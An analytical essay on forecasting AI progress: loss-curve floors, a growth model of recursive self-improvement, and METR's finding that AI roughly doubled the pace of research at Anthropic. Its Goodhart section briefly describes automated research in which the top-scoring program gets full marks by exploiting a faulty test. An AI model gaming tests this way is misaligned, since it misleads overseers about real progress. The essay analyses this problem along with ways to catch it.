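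The floor of the loss curve is the loss that remains when a model has used everything in the earlier text that could help predict the next token, including facts nobody has noticed. A perfect predictor would therefore know far more than any person, as Yudkowsky argued, so the floor isn't human level. No point higher on the curve marks human level either. People are poor at guessing exact tokens, and language models overtook them at it years ago, when the models were still bad at most other work. So a falling loss gives no reason to expect progress to stop at human level, but it also doesn't show when a model will pass people at anything that matters.

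Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. He may be right. In the earlier pendulum example, learning a law of physics lowered the average loss by only a few millionths, because few tokens depended on it. But learning how some rare file format arranges its brackets could lower the average by the same amount. The last small improvements before the floor might come from learning discoveries, trivia or both, and we can't tell which from the average loss.

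Lower loss doesn't guarantee more right answers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports this objection from researchers at Google DeepMind. Suppose model A gives the right token a probability of 0.40 and no other token more than 0.35, while model B gives the right token 0.45 and a wrong one 0.50. Model B has the lower loss on that token (0.80 against 0.92), but at low temperature it will choose the wrong token. Over large amounts of text, loss and accuracy usually improve together, but researchers have to check that for each ability.

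There has been one serious attempt to get from the loss to a date. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, explains a proposal by Barnett and Besiroglu to ask how long a model's text could pass for human writing. Suppose that a judge knows exactly how likely people and the model are to write each token. As the judge reads a text that a person wrote, the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of a human author grows by $L-E$ per token on average. To be 100 times as confident as at the start, the judge needs about

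$$\frac{\ln 100}{L-E}\approx\frac{4.6}{L-E}\ \text{tokens}$$

If the model is 0.1 above the floor, an ideal judge needs only 46 tokens to detect it. To go undetected for 4,600 tokens, roughly the length of a short scientific paper, the model would have to be within 0.001 of the floor. Closing that gap takes about $10^{13}$ times as much computing power if $\alpha$ is 0.15. A real judge is much less perceptive, which lowers the requirement, but Liu still estimated that human-like scientific papers would cost about 200 years of the world's total output.

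Less than three years later, a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 was helping to solve open problems in mathematics. The estimate may still have been right about perfect imitation, which was the standard it set, since those proofs may be easy to tell from human ones. But a proof can be correct without reading like a person's work. The estimate also left out trial-and-error training and what thousands of copies can do together. In this case, extending the trend in imitation loss made superhuman ability look much further away than it was, while critics of trend lines usually worry about the opposite mistake.

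Pachocki's next range, from 0.76 to 0.68, is a smaller test of whether the trend can be extended. OpenAI would cross it in about six months at the rate METR measured after February 2026, but would need more than three and a half years at the earlier rate. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities in this range, but says that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

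## Whether AI that does AI research makes gains compound

Extending a trend line means assuming that whatever drove past progress will keep working in much the same way. People did nearly all the AI research behind the trends so far. If AI systems take over that research and do it faster, the old trends will be a poor guide to the pace of future progress.

The third position in the dispute about copying is that copying could help bring about superintelligence, even if the success of imitation is weak evidence that superintelligence is near. A system that copied AI researchers well enough could do their work, which includes looking for ways of learning that go beyond copying. The ceiling objection has little force against this position, because the copy only has to match people at one job.

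Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks the number of top researchers behind today's biggest AI innovations may be only in the "double digits". Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes his scenario, in which a company runs thousands or millions of AI systems that do research as well as the best people. If each generation of these systems then designed a better one in less time than the previous generation took, gains would compound. Automation alone doesn't guarantee that, because the improvements also have to speed up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ones.

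### Patel's case for 2030

Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. By 13 November, he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects automated research to produce so much progress in one year that by 2030, and plausibly in 2027, AI systems will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

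He argues from mathematics, where machines solved famous problems by persisting and by connecting ideas from different fields. He thinks AI research depends on those skills even more than mathematics does, because companies can test a new method by running it.

Patel's example is the transformer. Researchers published this design in 2017, but many had already seen that attention, its central mechanism, could make training more parallel and carry information across long texts. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, told Patel that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, a tireless system that had read everything might have saved the field two years. But the right combination of ideas is easier to see in hindsight than it was in 2015, when researchers had a great many others to try.

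Patel expects AI that is skilled at AI research to lead to AI that is skilled at everything else. A reader called Jim objected that he used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel replied that current systems are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. But he said it is far better than GPT-3, a model from 2020, at nearly everything, including work that nobody singled out for improvement. He expects automated AI researchers to make as much progress in a single year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, producing a successor that is generally capable in the way people are.

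That answers Jim's objection, since a system can be a poor office worker and a good AI researcher. It also makes the forecast easier to check. GPT-3 and GPT-6 are about six years apart, so Patel's forecast requires progress at around six times the average pace over that period.

Cindy Wu, another reader, made a harder objection. Before AI can improve a score, somebody has to define one that a system can't raise by cheating, and she considers this "most of the game of making AGI". Patel answered that several good measures already exist:

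- the loss on text kept out of training;
- how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen;
- whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity;
- how many open mathematical problems it can solve.

He added that good learning methods tend to work in many areas. For example, researchers developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and those models then proved useful in other areas.

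The video-game test is the most persuasive of these measures because it tests learning quickly from little experience, which people still do better than AI. The relativity test would be hard to use as a daily guide because each new learning method would require training a model from scratch, little text survives from before 1700, and nearly every early attempt would score zero. Held-out loss is precise and takes little compute to measure, but OpenAI's graph showed that it can stay almost flat while models improve a great deal. Patel is right that AI research has checkable measures, but Wu's objection still applies to the parts of general ability that none of them captures well.

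### How improvements speed up or slow down

In July METR published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a new paper about the economics of recursive self-improvement, which models whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. A simple growth model shows what that depends on. Let $S$ be software efficiency, meaning how much a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power. Once AI does the research,

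$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt}=k\,S^{\beta(r-1)}$$

The left side is the proportional rate at which software improves, and $k$ sets the starting pace. The number $\beta$ measures how much harder improvements become to find. With research effort fixed, doubling $S$ would divide the pace by $2^\beta$. The returns to research, $r$, are the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Better software also gives the company more and better AI researchers, which multiplies the pace by $2^{\beta r}$ each time $S$ doubles.

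Suppose $\beta=1$ and $r=1.2$. Doubling efficiency makes the next improvements twice as hard to find, but the improved AI researchers get 2.3 times as much done. The pace rises by 15 per cent, so the next doubling takes 0.87 of the time of the last. With $r=0.8$ the researchers get only 1.74 times as much done, and the next doubling takes 1.15 times as long. These small differences add up. If the first doubling takes three months, the model gives:

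| Returns to research ($r$) | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 18.7 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 5 years |
| 1 | the same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 1.4 years |
| 2 | 0.5 times | 6 months |

Davidson thinks a thousandfold leap in capabilities within a year is possible. If that means a thousandfold gain in efficiency, or about ten doublings, the first doubling in the model would have to take about two months at $r=1.2$, or 18 days at $r=0.8$. So even with $r$ below 1, there could be a burst of progress if replacing a few dozen people with a million copies made the first doublings very quick, but progress would then slow down.

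For any $r$ above 1, efficiency in the formula also reaches infinity in a finite time, which is impossible. Every task must require some minimum amount of computing, and $r$ has to fall below 1 as software approaches that minimum. Nobody knows how far away it is. The formula also doesn't specify how much efficiency superintelligence requires. A thousandfold gain would let a company do the same work with a thousandth of the chips, or train a much stronger model on the chips it has, but the formula doesn't specify how much stronger.

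### What is known about the returns to research

Researchers estimate $r$ from past data by dividing the rate at which software improved by the rate at which research effort grew. For Patel and Han's small models, the computing power needed to reach the same scores fell by a factor of 1.57 each year, or 0.65 doublings of efficiency a year. That makes $r$ about 0.65 if research effort doubled every year over that period, and about 1.3 if it doubled every two years. The estimate can therefore be above or below 1, depending on how researchers count effort.

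Research effort is hard to measure because it includes the number of researchers, their skill and the chips they use for experiments. The estimate also depends on how progress is measured. Patel and Han's figure covers only pretraining, so including gains from later training would raise it. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for $r$. They thought automated research would probably compress more than three years of progress into one, but probably not more than ten.

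This range is wide enough to cover nearly everything in the table, from a process that slows sharply to one that finishes within months. The historical record also comes from human researchers, whose numbers grew gradually. Adding a million copies of one AI system at once might bring lower returns, because the copies would tend to have the same ideas, or higher returns, because they could share everything they learned.

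### When the number of chips stays fixed

AI research uses computing power as well as thought. Suppose research effort is

$$E=L^{a}K^{1-a}$$

where $L$ is the amount of work by researchers, human or artificial, $K$ is the computing power for experiments, and $a$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the researchers' work contributes. If better software increases only $L$, the exponent in the growth model becomes $\beta(ar-1)$. The gains then accelerate only if $ar$ is above 1. With $r=1.2$, $a$ has to be above 0.83. If $a$ is 0.6, the same $r$ gives an effective value of 0.72, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

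A good reply is that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, which effectively raises $K$ and restores some of the loop's strength. How much it restores depends on which experiments matter. If results from small models reliably hold for large ones, a company can test a thousand ideas on the chips that one idea used to need. But if an idea's value is visible only in the largest models, each test still needs a full-sized run, and those runs grow with every generation.

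The formula also generously assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of chips. But faster thinking doesn't shorten a training run. Researchers can run other experiments in the meantime, though any that depend on the result have to wait.

The number of chips also doesn't stay fixed for long, because companies can use the revenue from better models to buy more. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's revenue from Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of that acceleration could have happened without any one company growing faster. OpenAI's revenue was growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. This feedback loop also depends on building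 factories and power stations, which takes much longer than rewriting a program.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (Cunningham, Nate Rush, Whitfill and Hjalmar Wijk, 5 November 2026) is the most direct evidence about whether AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including unreleased models' scores, training efficiency figures and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews.

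Earlier, in July, METR (2026) had much less access when it estimated how writing eight times as much code would affect a researcher's total output. If coding took half of her time before AI, and a standard economic formula holds, her output is multiplied by $8^{0.5}\approx2.8$. Other standard models also gave a multiple above two. The calculation makes the large assumption that each line is as good and as concise as older code, but AI agents can write long programs where a short one would do.

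The November assessment measured progress in the models themselves using AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to passages that Mowshowitz quotes, scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though its staff wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

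METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change. If that's right, software progress sped up by more than the headline figure of 1.9 times. For example, if half of the earlier progress came from growing computing power and half from better software, and the computing half continued at its old pace, software progress had to become 2.8 times as fast for overall progress to become 1.9 times as fast.

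METR's best guess was that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in research. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. The timing fits, since the acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR thought they couldn't explain why it lasted. METR was very uncertain about the 80 per cent figure and thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

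Most of this speed-up came from people working with AI. One researcher described finding promising directions because colleagues could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). But METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, but people still supervise that work.

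Staff gave much higher estimates of their own gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them around 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. METR treated these quick Slack polls as very weak evidence.

Even so, a twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with a doubling for the company. In the formula for research effort, 12 times as much work with $a=0.4$ and the same chips raises effort about 2.7 times, close to the increase in software progress in the example above. But with $a=0.4$, the loop accelerates only if $r$ is above 2.5, unless software also makes experiments cheaper. Limited computing power would then explain why large personal gains had a modest effect on the company, and would also make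 it harder for the gains to compound.

### How far to trust the doubling

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It also refused a few requests for data. The public must therefore rely heavily on METR's judgement. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said publishing what drove the speed-up could show other developers how to repeat it.

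We have some reasons to trust METR on this. It takes no payment from AI companies, although KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that the companies give it access and free use of their models. It has also criticised Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on AI research in the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey and overlooked how much research could speed up before full automation. In November, METR added that the public report from August "overall understates" the acceleration.

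Other analyses of the benchmark scores give smaller numbers:

| Analysis | Pace compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| METR, including unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model, without the newest internal models | 1.7 times |
| dprkay's line through only the largest models | 1.63 times |
| Ord, allowing for a jump at Mythos | about 1.4 times |

Ord objects that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models. Such a run usually brings a one-time jump, and a trend line that treats the jump as part of the slope will be too steep. This is a fair reading of the public scores. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR relied mostly on the evidence that Anthropic redacted, which METR says strengthened its view. Outsiders can't test that reply, so the lower estimate deserves more weight from them than from METR.

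The speed-up also looks smaller when one compares Anthropic with its rivals instead of with its own past. Anthropic may partly have been catching up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 could have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster. But 80,000 Hours reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on METR's result using public data and ended up convinced by it.

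All these figures describe tasks whose answers are easy to grade. Work that is harder to grade may not have sped up as much. The index can also miss progress, since AI's scores in mathematics weren't rising much faster even while AI systems were solving some of the field's hardest problems. Some speed-up at Anthropic seems likely, and AI probably caused a good part of it, but it's unclear whether the true figure is 1.4 or 2.

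### Whether a faster pace is a compounding one

Gains compound only if a company's pace keeps rising because the models keep improving. A company that doubles its pace and stays there has sped up only once. METR's measurement covers only about a year, which is too short to distinguish a single speedup from compounding. In one year, a company working steadily at 1.9 times its old pace makes as much progress as it used to make in 1.9 years, and so does a company whose pace rises evenly from 1.5 to 2.3 times its old pace. In the following year, the first company again makes 1.9 years' worth of progress at the old pace, while the second makes 2.7 years' worth if its pace keeps rising at the same rate.

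METR thought the speed-up might already be increasing and couldn't rule out much faster progress within six months. It looked for shortages of algorithmic ideas, chips and data, and found none that seemed likely to prevent further progress in the next 12 months. Its staff weren't confident about this, because they had changed their minds about these limits several times. Finding no obstacle in 11 weeks of partial access is some evidence that the loop can continue, but much weaker evidence about $r$.

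Naam estimated in September that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an intelligence explosion. METR's report came out later, and its evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic may be a reason to revise his estimate of how strong the feedback already is. The speed-up doesn't by itself show that the feedback is strong enough for an explosion, because the strength of the feedback is how much each improvement in AI adds to the pace of the next, and this doesn't necessarily double when the pace does.

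OpenAI has also reported that, over the summer, the top tenth of its researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 worth of internal coding agents a day each to more than $7,000 worth. These figures measure an input to research, not the resulting progress. If seven times as much use of agents produced only a little more progress, that would suggest steeply falling returns.

Patel's forecast needs a pace about six times the average of 2020 to 2026, and METR measured a pace about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025. The periods and measures differ, so one figure can't simply be subtracted from the other, but most of the acceleration Patel expects hasn't happened yet. Todd extends Anthropic's figures on who leads the research, and projects that Claude will lead it by mid-2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The trend he extends starts below 1 per cent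 and has gone only a quarter of the way, and the remaining tasks are probably harder to hand over than the first ones were.

### Research that nobody can score quickly

Two papers by AI agents show what may be hard about the remaining tasks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did similarly on one of the questions.

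Two papers are a very small sample, and the study came out before METR's report, which covers stronger models. Its result still fits METR's finding in October that AI could do much of the work around a research question but people still made the most important contributions. If people still have to judge which results are worth having, the speed of their judgement will limit the loop however fast agents write code. The limit might be fairly loose, because one good researcher can direct many agents, but it would prevent the runaway growth in the model, which assumes that AI does the research.

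Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* is named after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An AI company that automates research will select whichever changes raise its scores. If a change's score is its real value plus an error of the same typical size, and both follow a bell curve, then the best-scoring change out of a thousand will, on average, be a real improvement but only half as large as its score suggests, because the other half is error.

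The result is worse when errors are usually tiny but occasionally huge, as when a program gets full marks by exploiting a faulty test. With enough attempts, the top-scoring program will almost certainly be one that did this. Faster research makes this more likely because it allows more attempts between human checks. Developers can repair each faulty test they notice, and they can try a change on a different test, where it will usually do worse than expected if it only exploited the first. These methods work well for programming and for held-out loss.

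Reed mainly argues that other fields need feedback from the real world, which applies to work where no second test is quick. A better learning method could reduce how much feedback a system needs, as Forethought argues, but it couldn't eliminate that need in medicine or politics. Reed's argument doesn't depend on the pace METR measured, and it would hold even if the true figure were 3. It applies most strongly to the last step of Patel's forecast, in which excellent AI researchers lead to excellence in every field within about a year.

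### How long experts expect the last step to take

In 2022 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to estimate how soon after that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions. The median answers gave a 10 per cent chance within two years and a 60 per cent chance within thirty. Respondents answered before ChatGPT came out, and years before AI had visibly sped up its own development.

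The survey's starting point is also much later than Patel's. He starts counting when AI matches the best AI researchers, which could happen while machines are still bad at plumbing or running a company. Someone could agree with him about that year of rapid progress and still accept the survey's long interval, because most of the progress would come before machines could do every task.

Interviews with AI researchers led to another estimate, that automation would make progress 2 to 20 times faster, Transformer reports. At twice the old pace, the six years of progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 would take three years, and at 20 times, less than four months. METR's pilot study report, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, notes that in some economic models, many years of progress happen in months. At the time of publication, METR thought AI might match human researchers on challenging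 months-long projects in "under a decade" if trends held.

METR's November report led some people to expect superintelligence much sooner. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He said he had been seriously wrong and that the report made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely to him. Shlegeris estimated about a one in three chance that AI companies would build it within the next year.

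Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is AI speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August the company said its models hadn't reached that threshold. In November McCandlish promised that it would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic has since said, in its latest filing for a stock-market listing, that it has crossed the threshold, based on both the current pace and what it expects from its next models.
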